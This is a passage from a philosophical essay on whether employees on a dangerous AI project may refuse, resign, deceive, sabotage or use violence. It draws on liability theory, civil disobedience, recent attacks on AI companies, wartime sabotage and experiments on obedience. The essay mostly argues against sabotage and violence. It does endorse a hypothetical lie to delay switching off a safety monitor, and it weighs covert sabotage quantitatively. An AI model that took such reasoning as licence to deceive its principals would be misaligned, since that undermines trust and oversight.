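McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm, even if the person is not blameworthy. In his best-known example, a driver looks after her car and drives carefully, but through freak bad luck the car swerves towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may defend himself even if this kills her, because she chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk to others, and the pedestrian did not choose to bear that risk. Critics such as Jonathan Quong reply that she did only what she was entitled to do, so she keeps her rights.

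If McMahan is right, the directors and the lead designer look liable, since they chose to impose a far larger risk than any driver does. But the driver becomes liable only when her car is heading for the pedestrian, so nobody may shoot her as she leaves her garage. Most of the time, a project with a 10% chance of disaster is more like the car leaving the garage, because nobody can yet tell whether it will ever threaten anyone.

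A defender of force could answer with a different case. A man points a revolver at a stranger and is about to pull the trigger. One chamber in ten holds a bullet. It seems right that the stranger may defend himself, even though the gun will probably not fire, so a 10% risk can be enough for liability. But the man has no good reason to pull the trigger, and anyone can check the risk by counting the chambers. The directors think their system will cure diseases, and informed people disagree about whether the risk is 10%, 1% or close to nothing, so someone who attacks them would be endangering their lives on the basis of her own estimate.

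The philosopher Seth Lazar raised a dilemma for McMahan's views on war that also applies to a large workforce. If a small contribution to a threat makes someone liable to attack, then the cafeteria worker, the investors and perhaps the customers are liable too, and the theory permits attacks on a large part of the population. If liability requires a large contribution, then most of the staff are not liable, and neither are many ordinary soldiers. McMahan can reply that liability comes in degrees, so that a person who contributes little is liable only to a little harm. That would rule out killing the cafeteria worker, but it would also rule out killing nearly all the engineers, since each adds only about 1 in 10,000 to the risk.

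### Necessity, proportionality and success

The argument for violence fails most clearly on necessity. In an open society, an employee who fears a disaster can refuse, resign, testify, sue, or campaign for a law. These methods are slow, but they have some effect. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic had delayed its next big training run by late November, and nobody had needed to use violence or damage property to bring that about. A person who has tried three of these methods without success has not shown that the others would fail.

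Judging necessity also depends on who would be harmed, not only on how badly. McMahan describes a victim who can save himself either by breaking his attacker's arm or by doing less harm to an innocent bystander. He should break the arm, because the attacker has made himself liable to that harm and the bystander hasn't. Attacks on buildings tend to put the risk on the wrong people. The directors are insured and often elsewhere, while cleaners, guards, neighbours and firefighters are not liable but may be in danger.

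Proportionality rules out very little violence here because, as with thresholds, almost any harm looks small next to a billion deaths. Someone who thinks a pause would cause millions of deaths could use the same argument to justify violence against the people campaigning for one.

An attack on staff would also be unlikely to succeed. Disarming the man with the revolver ends the danger, but if somebody killed one of the engineer's directors, the other staff would still have the designs, machines and money, and they would have a new reason to distrust their critics.

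Some philosophers deny that defence must have a chance of success to be justified. A woman who cannot stop a rapist may still fight back, even if she will only hurt him. This is convincing because he is certainly wronging her, and by fighting she stands up for herself. It does not support attacking an engineer on behalf of strangers over a disputed probability of harm. Those strangers have not asked for the attacker's help, and most of them would be horrified by it. The attacker also acts without consulting the public, as critics accuse AI companies of doing.

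The conditions are easier to meet for mild acts. Suppose a director orders the engineer to switch off a safety monitor tonight. An inspector is due in the morning, and if the engineer refuses, a less careful colleague will switch it off within the hour. She pretends that the job is taking longer than expected. The danger is specific, the lie does little harm, and the delay will probably work where open refusal would not. Her lie seems permissible on any view except one that forbids all lying. Her case is very different from that of someone who decides to deceive an employer for years because the whole industry is dangerous.

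### Civil and uncivil disobedience

Political philosophers have a separate tradition of justifying lawbreaking for moral reasons. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. The protester accepts the legal penalty, which shows the majority that she is sincere and respects the law in general. Rawls thought civil disobedience justifiable in a nearly just society when the injustice is serious and clear, normal political appeals have failed, and the protest will not lead to a breakdown of order.

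Covert sabotage fails this test because the saboteur hides what she has done and hopes to avoid the penalty. Protesters who blockaded OpenAI's San Francisco office in February 2025 came closer, since they locked its front doors in public and police arrested them. But Rawls was thinking of clear injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, which the majority could recognise by its own principles. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how likely a disaster is, and it is harder to appeal to the conscience of someone who does not believe the forecast.

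Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that Rawls's standard is too narrow. She defends some "uncivil" disobedience, by which she means acts that are covert, evasive, offensive or even violent. People who hid runaway slaves had to work in secret, and it would be absurd to criticise them for not turning themselves in. Delmas thinks principles that philosophers use to support a duty to obey the law, such as fairness and a duty to rescue people in peril, can also support a duty to break it. She still expects resisters to respect others' basic interests and to look for less harmful methods.

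Delmas is convincing about secrecy, and her argument could justify a leaker who hides her identity from a company that would ruin her. It supports sabotage less well. The people who hid slaves could see whom they were rescuing and from what, and hiding someone puts nobody else in danger. If the engineer wrecks equipment, she uses force against people who dispute that anyone needs rescuing, and the public cannot hold her to account because it does not know who she is.

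Andreas Malm goes further in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), a book mainly about strategy for the climate movement. Malm thinks decades of strictly peaceful protest have not stopped companies from investing in fossil fuels, and that activists should be willing to damage the property that causes emissions. He opposes violence against people. He also thinks movements we now remember as peaceful, such as the suffragettes and the struggle against apartheid, benefited from a radical flank, a more extreme wing that made the moderates look reasonable.

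Malm's critics mostly dispute his historical claims. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or win territory. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Malm answers that many campaigns they count as nonviolent included riots and arson. Omar Wasow (2020) studied American protests of the 1960s and found that violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 election. On the other side, experiments by Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) found that reading about a group with radical tactics made people more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement.

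The evidence on whether a radical flank helps is therefore mixed, and none of it comes from a dispute like the one over AI. Malm's argument also applies poorly to AI. Scientists can measure what a power station emits and agree that it does harm, whereas an AI project may never harm anybody. Malm's distinction between damaging property and harming people is also hard to maintain in practice, since a person who sets fire to a building cannot be sure that it is empty.

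### Would sabotage make a disaster less likely?

For a consequentialist, sabotage could be very valuable if a few months' delay gave researchers time to fix a dangerous fault or allowed a treaty to come into force. But the engineer can sabotage only the project she works on, and people who worry about safety tend to work for the companies they consider most careful.

Suppose two companies are racing. If the careful one finishes first, the chance of disaster is 6%. If its careless rival does, the chance is 16%. The careful company has a 60% chance of winning, so the overall risk is:

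0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 16% = 10%

Now suppose an employee of the careful company secretly delays it, so that each company has an even chance of winning:

0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 16% = 11%

If a disaster would kill a billion people, she has added 10 million expected deaths. But if the delay gave safety researchers enough time to cut both companies' risks by a tenth, the overall risk would be 9.9%, and sabotage would be very slightly the better choice. She would have to estimate these figures alone, because she could hardly ask her colleagues to check them. Secrecy therefore removes the best protection against the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts.

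Sabotage also makes employers less likely to trust other worried employees. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks could publicly agree with Jacob Coxon and keep their jobs running safety teams at Anthropic, presumably because the company trusted them not to harm it. A company that discovered a saboteur on its safety staff would have good reason to keep anyone who sounded worried away from important systems. In the starting example for the resignation formula, an engineer who stays lowers the risk by a net 4 in 100,000, not counting any public warning. If the company drove out 100 people like her and nobody heard their objections, the risk would rise by 400 in 100,000, or 4 million expected deaths. The company might also cut back on the outside testing that lets anyone else check its work.

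Quietly working slowly on purpose has smaller downsides, but it usually achieves less too. Managers give important work to people who do it well, so an engineer who does this may lose the influence that made it worth staying. A consequentialist should therefore want her to be good at her job and free to refuse work.

### Attacks on AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors after an apparent threat from a former member of the protest group Stop AI, WIRED reported. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police, and alerted security staff at the major companies.

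The most serious attack came in April 2026. A 20-year-old Texan threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he meant to kill Altman, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. They also allege that he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. The attack injured nobody. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If he was, the case is weak evidence about whether arguments over AI risk lead people who are well to violence.

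Four days before that attack, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a local data centre said that someone had fired 13 shots into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend of AI-related violence at that point. By July, violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026). Threats are hard to interpret, though. In December, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot he would blow up the company's headquarters. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) says he was apparently joking because he was frustrated with the chatbot's answers.

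Other people have attacked only property. One night in September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, according to *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that one slogan read "burn the data centers" and that the premises of a nearby AI company were also damaged. Wilkins presents the vandalism as a sign of wider popular anger, but ten people are weak evidence of that. If the vandals feared a catastrophe from AI, Mila was also a strange target, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning of that danger.

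None of the people accused in these cases was an employee trying to stop their own project, and there is no documented case of an AI researcher or developer planning political violence, so the cases are more useful as evidence about backlash. *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence within days of the attack on Altman's home. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how peaceful campaigners had to answer questions about a man they hardly knew. The damage was not permanent, since Coxon's warning found an enormous audience five months later, but it is hard to find anything the attack achieved for people who fear AI.

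According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had posted 34 messages on the campaign group's public chat server over about two years, had no role in the group, and had received a warning from moderators over one ambiguous message. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no organised way to act may act alone. This is plausible, though PauseAI has an obvious interest in believing it, and access to its server did not prevent this attack.

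PauseAI US, the American branch of PauseAI, makes volunteers sign an agreement to avoid violence and obey the law, and checks protest signs for images, such as blood, that people could read as a threat. It says Stop AI's founders started their own group because PauseAI would not let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. These rules are stricter than Rawls's, which allow people to break the law openly. They make sense for a group whose critics will blame it for anything its supporters do.

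The campaigners condemned the attack on moral grounds, not just as bad tactics. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that such attacks work against its aims but that, "more to the point, they are morally wrong". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) calls the attack "utterly indefensible". OpenAI's statement, quoted by KRDO, rejects violence against anyone, regardless of which laboratory they work for or which side of the debate they are on. The duty-based condemnation is also better tactics, because people have more reason to trust a group that rules out violence than one that would reconsider if violence started to work.

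### Wartime saboteurs

People who defend sabotage often appeal to the Second World War, and Oskar Schindler is the strongest example. His last factory, at Brünnlitz, produced one wagonload of live ammunition in just under eight months, and he gave officials false production figures to keep it open. He easily meets the conditions for defensive harm. The regime was certainly murdering people, the workers he protected would probably have died without him, and he could not have refused openly and survived. He also owned the factory and damaged no one else's property, and hardly anyone thinks he had a duty to report his output honestly to the SS.

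Some writers have claimed that the physicist Werner Heisenberg did something similar by holding back the German bomb. Thomas Powers made the fullest case in *Heisenberg's War* (1993). Many historians doubt it, partly because of secret British recordings of captured German physicists at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, in 1945. Heisenberg at first did not believe the news about Hiroshima, and he greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. He worked out a much better answer within about a week, which suggests that he had not studied the problem properly before. His colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed that they had failed because they had not really wanted to succeed, but Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission, said he did not believe that.

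The dispute has lasted for decades because deliberate slowness looks like ordinary failure. For the same reason, if an engineer stays on a dangerous project and says she is secretly holding it back, her colleagues can't check her claim. Anyone could make the same claim after a disaster. She may not be sure herself whether she is working slowly out of principle or because she is tired of the job.

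Allied governments authorized the raids on Norwegian heavy water. Germany wanted heavy water, a rare form of water useful in some nuclear reactors, from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. An Allied attempt to destroy the plant in 1942 failed, and 41 men died. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked the equipment without killing anyone. American bombers attacked the site that November and killed about 20 civilians. The following February, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, and 18 people died, most of them Norwegian civilians.

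The Allies had strong reasons to fear a Nazi bomb, so the raids were probably right given the evidence at the time. But German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project, and Germany was nowhere near building one. Some of the best-justified sabotage in history therefore killed innocent people to prevent a danger that had largely passed. A private saboteur, who has no intelligence service and nobody to overrule her, should expect to make worse mistakes.

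The law treats these cases differently from an attack on a civilian company. Norway was at war, its government in exile was working with the British, and the laws of war allow soldiers to attack military targets if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. An AI company in California is not at war, its staff are civilians, and courts and legislatures can order it to stop. A private person who attacked it would have only the defences in ordinary criminal law. Self-defence generally requires an imminent unlawful attack, and necessity generally requires that there was no reasonable legal alternative. A disputed 10% risk at some unknown date meets neither requirement. These rules do not settle what is moral, but they exist partly because people who are sure they face an emergency are often wrong.

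### Force by states

In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He said countries should track sales of advanced chips and be willing to destroy by airstrike a data centre that broke the ban. This is the proposal people most often confuse with a call for private violence, but he later made clear that he was not asking individuals to attack anyone.

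Most people accept that authority affects whether an act is justified, although a critic might say that a bombing is the same act whoever carries it out. A government may collect taxes, for example, but a neighbour who takes the same sum for the same good cause is a thief. Force used under a treaty would also have advantages that no private attacker can offer. Companies would know the rules in advance and could avoid any force by obeying them. Officials would have to justify their decisions to somebody, and inspectors could check the facts before anyone acted. A treaty could also stop every competitor at once, which removes the consequentialist's worry that a careless rival would take the lead.

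State force still needs its own justification. Yudkowsky's proposal covers countries that never signed the agreement, and the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. An airstrike on a nuclear power could start a war that kills more people than the data centre would have. He accepts some risk of such a war because he thinks unrestrained development will almost certainly kill everyone, but a government that puts the chance of extinction at 1% should not accept the same risk. Necessity and proportionality also apply to states, so they should try inspections, sanctions and negotiation first.

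If the engineer thinks somebody must be able to shut her project down by force, she has a reason to help governments reach an agreement. She knows how people on such a project hide mistakes and what an inspector would need to see, and she can share that knowledge openly.

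## What do experiments show about refusing, complying and blaming?

An engineer who refuses a task, resigns or warns the public has to guess whether someone will take her place, whether her colleagues will follow her, and whether outsiders will trust her more or less. Psychologists and economists have studied small versions of these reactions, mostly with students. Their experiments can't settle how people ought to behave, but they can test the factual premises about replaceability, example and trust that both duty-based and outcome-based arguments rely on.

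### "Someone else will do it" in the laboratory

For *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people €10 to let a healthy young mouse die. Participants watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber and knew that a mouse they saved would live for about two years in good conditions. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone took the money.

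Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if any member took the €10. Anyone who expected another member to take the money could reason that refusing would not save any mice. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and all the mice died.

For someone who cares only about results, the number of deaths to expect from taking the money is:

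8 × the chance that all seven others refuse

If the chance that the other seven all refuse is above 1 in 8, a participant who takes the money should expect to kill more than one mouse, so she ought to be more reluctant than somebody deciding alone. In the experiment 41.4% refused, so the chance that seven other people picked at random would all refuse was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%. Taking the money therefore killed about 0.02 mice on average, and the excuse was factually correct. The 53 people who refused gave up €530 between them and saved no mice, although all 128 would have lived if everybody had refused.

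Most participants did not realise how little their choice mattered. About half put the chance that all the others would refuse at 10% or more. People who thought their choice mattered were also less likely to take the money. Of the 17 participants who expected nobody else in their group to take it, only one did. These results fit the suspicion that workers overestimate their own influence, but here the mistake made people more likely to refuse. An engineer who learns how replaceable she is may find it easier to do something she thinks is wrong.

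About 18% of participants who saw no chance of making a difference still refused. They may have been following a duty-based rule, since refusing cost them €10 and, as far as they knew, achieved nothing.

Falk and Szech found a similar pattern when people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups where one selfish choice was enough to cancel the whole group's donation, 58.3% of 120 people kept the money. In a third version, 240 people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, only 8 of the 153 people who chose later gave up their €10.

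Few deontologists would think it wrong to keep €10 when there is no longer a donation to destroy. It is therefore hasty to conclude, as the 2017 paper suggests, that those eight were following a deontological rule and that such people are rarer than trolley surveys imply. The mouse experiment is a fairer test, because taking the money there always meant agreeing to the killing of a mouse.

An earlier mouse experiment by Falk and Szech seemed to show that markets erode morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated it with extra conditions and found that the erosion came from repeated play, not trading. The group experiments avoid this problem because their main comparisons involve a single decision. When people in the charity experiment chose a second time, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that chose simultaneously, 14.2 in groups that took turns, and less than one among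 people who decided alone.

These groups resemble a project with many applicants, where one willing person is enough to fill a post. They are a poor model of a project that needs twenty scarce specialists, where one refusal could stop the work. Falk and Szech advise organisations that want moral behaviour to make individuals responsible for decisions. A company could do this by requiring a named safety researcher to approve each release.

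Participants also had no reason to think that anyone else would kill the mice more cruelly, so the results don't test the stronger argument that a successor would be more reckless. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, used a version of this argument in 2016 to defend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, saying that other Western countries would sell the weapons with fewer scruples. Falk and Szech suspect that such arguments are often excuses, since people behave worse in groups even when no such argument is available. They may be right about many people, but the argument can still be true when someone uses it as an excuse.

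### When a norm blocks the excuse

People may not always use the replaceability excuse. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports experiments in which people did not rely on it when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious in the published version, saying only that their data are consistent with a clear norm having this effect.

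In the mouse experiment, 46% of people who were alone and fully responsible gassed a healthy mouse for €10, which suggests that the norm against doing so was not very clear. The experiment may therefore not be a counterexample, though it seems like one because many people would say that gassing the mouse is wrong.

If a clear norm does block the excuse, it matters a great deal whether there is a norm against building dangerous AI. Scott Alexander thinks that any norm against supporting the leading companies has already broken down. If so, workers who would never use the excuse to justify an obvious crime may use it freely about their jobs. If norms block the excuse, consequentialists also have a reason to value a refusal that changes nothing directly, because enough public refusals might help establish a norm. We can't tell from Bartling and Özdemir's results how many refusals that would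 take.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962 are the most famous evidence about disobeying orders. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock every time he made a mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was acting and the shocks were fake. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went all the way. The proportion varied enormously between versions:

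| Version | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the learner cries out from the next room | 40 | 25 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 40 | 4 |
| Another teacher gives the shocks while the participant reads out the words | 40 | 37 |
| The participant chooses the voltage, without orders | 40 | 1 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 20 | 3 |

In the version with two rebels, both played by actors, one stopped at 150 volts and moved to another part of the room, and the other did the same at 210 volts. The experimenter then told the participant to carry on alone. Of the 40 participants, 36 refused to finish. Most of these denied that the rebels had been decisive, but one said he had not thought of stopping until the others did.

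The version of the experiment in which someone else gave the shocks is more worrying for a large project. Nearly all participants went along when they only had to read out words, and most people working on a dangerous technology are at least that far from any harm. Christopher Kutz would hold such helpers accountable for the plan they joined, but the participants seem to have found it easy to help.

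Haslam and colleagues warn that many participants seem to have doubted that the set-up was real, and that the experimenter often departed from his script. The effect of rebels may also be less reliable than it appears in the table. In Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009, which stopped at 150 volts, 70% of people were ready to go further in the standard version, and 63% were ready to after watching one other person refuse. The psychologist Arthur Miller argued that Burger's procedure differed too much from Milgram's for anyone to explain the result clearly. For example, Milgram used two rebels and Burger one.

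In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) used a task much closer to office work. They recruited 600 students at the University of Palermo and put 100 in each of six conditions. A researcher told participants that he planned to keep people in sensory deprivation for 72 hours. He admitted that 24 hours of it had caused anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that he cared more about his career than about anyone's safety. Then he asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message to recruit other students, without mentioning the dangers.

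When participants faced the researcher alone, 21% refused. When two actors sitting beside the participant refused, 76% of participants also refused. When the researcher instead mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% of participants refused, which was too close to the 21% who refused alone to distinguish from chance.

This may help explain why Jacob Coxon's resignation reached so many people without causing a mass departure from Anthropic. Most of his former colleagues read about his refusal on a screen and did not have to keep working in front of him. The comparison is loose because Coxon gave detailed reasons and senior colleagues backed him, while the Palermo students heard only a remark about a stranger.

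The rebels in both experiments stayed in the room after refusing, so an engineer who openly refuses a task and keeps her job might influence her colleagues more than one who resigns. Neither experiment tested this directly, and an employer could move her to another team. But this influence is a possible benefit of staying, and she should count it when she uses the formula for resigning.

Seeing others refuse can also lead people to refuse without changing their moral views. One Palermo student said they would have written the message if the other two had not objected. In another condition, the researcher also asked participants to attend a series of long meetings, and 59% refused. One of them thought the research was valuable but did not want to go to the meetings. So a person who refuses isn't necessarily acting on conscience, and someone who leaves a harmful project because colleagues left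 might have been just as willing to join it if they had joined.

These motives hardly matter to a consequentialist who only wants the work to stop. A deontologist can also welcome the refusals but has less reason to admire the people who refused.

### What people predict they would do

In the sixth Palermo condition, participants read a description of the task, and 86% predicted that they would refuse. Among people who were actually given the task, 21% refused. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at most about one in four of those who predicted a refusal would have refused in practice.

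An earlier version of the experiment, in the Netherlands, gave a similar result. Participants could report the researcher to an ethics committee. Of 149 people, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him. In a separate group of 138 people who only predicted what they would do, 4% thought they would comply.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo interpret this gap cautiously. Asking people what they would do may suggest to them that something is wrong, whereas a participant in the room might see a friendly researcher who needs help. Compliance also depends heavily on the task. In *Defying unjust authority* (2010), they told people to make increasingly hostile comments to another participant. Most refused at some point, and only 30% followed the orders to insult him. Even with these doubts, the difference between 86% and 21% is large enough to be worrying.

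The experiments are especially relevant to someone who joins a dangerous project planning to leave if it becomes reckless. Her plan is a prediction about how she will behave under pressure from people she likes. She may not refuse a bad order when it comes, so she should heavily discount the good she expects to do by refusing. Writing down in advance what would make her quit, as one Anthropic researcher did, seems sensible, though the experiments did not test it.

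Practice at refusing may also help. In one Palermo condition, a professor first asked participants to support a false complaint against a colleague. Of those who turned him down, 42% also refused to write the recruitment message, twice the rate among people who had not met him. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo excluded the five people who agreed to help the professor, but that is too few to explain the difference. An engineer who objects to small things early may therefore find it easier to object to a large one.

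### Whom people trust

Consequentialists who recommend keeping ordinary rules often say that people distrust anyone who would break them for the greater good. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested this claim in 2016 with five studies using cases like the man on the footbridge. Participants generally rated people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several as more moral and trustworthy than people who accepted the sacrifice, and trusted the refusers with more money in economic games.

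Later research supports the basic finding, but in 2018 Valerio Capraro and colleagues found that others judged people who rejected such a sacrifice to be more generous and cooperative than they were, so their reputation is partly undeserved. An engineer who depends on a regulator's trust still has to care about that reputation, even if consequentialists are just as reliable as anybody else.

It also matters which part of consequentialism a person accepts. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, measures agreement with nine statements. Five are about impartial beneficence, including the view that a person must make a large personal sacrifice to save a stranger. The other four are about acceptance of instrumental harm, including the view that harming an innocent person can be right if it is necessary to help several others. Among the general public,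 the two attitudes are only weakly related. People with more empathy tend to score higher on impartial beneficence, and those with more psychopathic traits on instrumental harm.

This distinction fits the engineer's options. She shows impartial concern if she gives up her shares to warn strangers about a danger, and a willingness to wrong some people to help others if she lies to a regulator or wrecks equipment to protect those strangers. The survey that found most effective altruists leaning towards utilitarianism doesn't separate those who would harm somebody for the greater good from those who just think that distant people matter as much as their neighbours.

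Everett, Crockett and other colleagues later asked almost 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders' decisions in the Covid-19 pandemic. People had less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to save more, but more trust in leaders who wanted to help whoever needed it most, regardless of nationality. If this carries over to AI, campaigners can argue for the interests of all humanity without losing trust, provided they rule out sabotage and deceit. The study concerned public leaders, though. In four studies from 2018, Everett and colleagues found that people preferred friends and spouses who were partial to those close to them, and people may want colleagues to be less impartial too.

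None of these studies asked what people think of someone who quits a dangerous project. Research on whistleblowers comes closer, and it suggests that the engineer may get little sympathy at work. According to Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), whistleblowing can make a group more cooperative and less selfish, but people who took part in questionable behaviour often disparage those who speak out against it. They describe the decision to report wrongdoing as a trade-off between fairness and loyalty, so colleagues who put loyalty first may consider it a betrayal even when outsiders think it courageous.

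In a 2008 study, Benoît Monin and colleagues found that participants who had already completed an objectionable task disliked somebody who refused to do it, while observers who had not taken part liked him. Those who had taken part probably disliked him because his refusal made them look bad. If the engineer's colleagues react the same way, their hostility is poor evidence that she is wrong. She also has a reason to object before they start a task, when they can still join her without admitting that they have done anything wrong.
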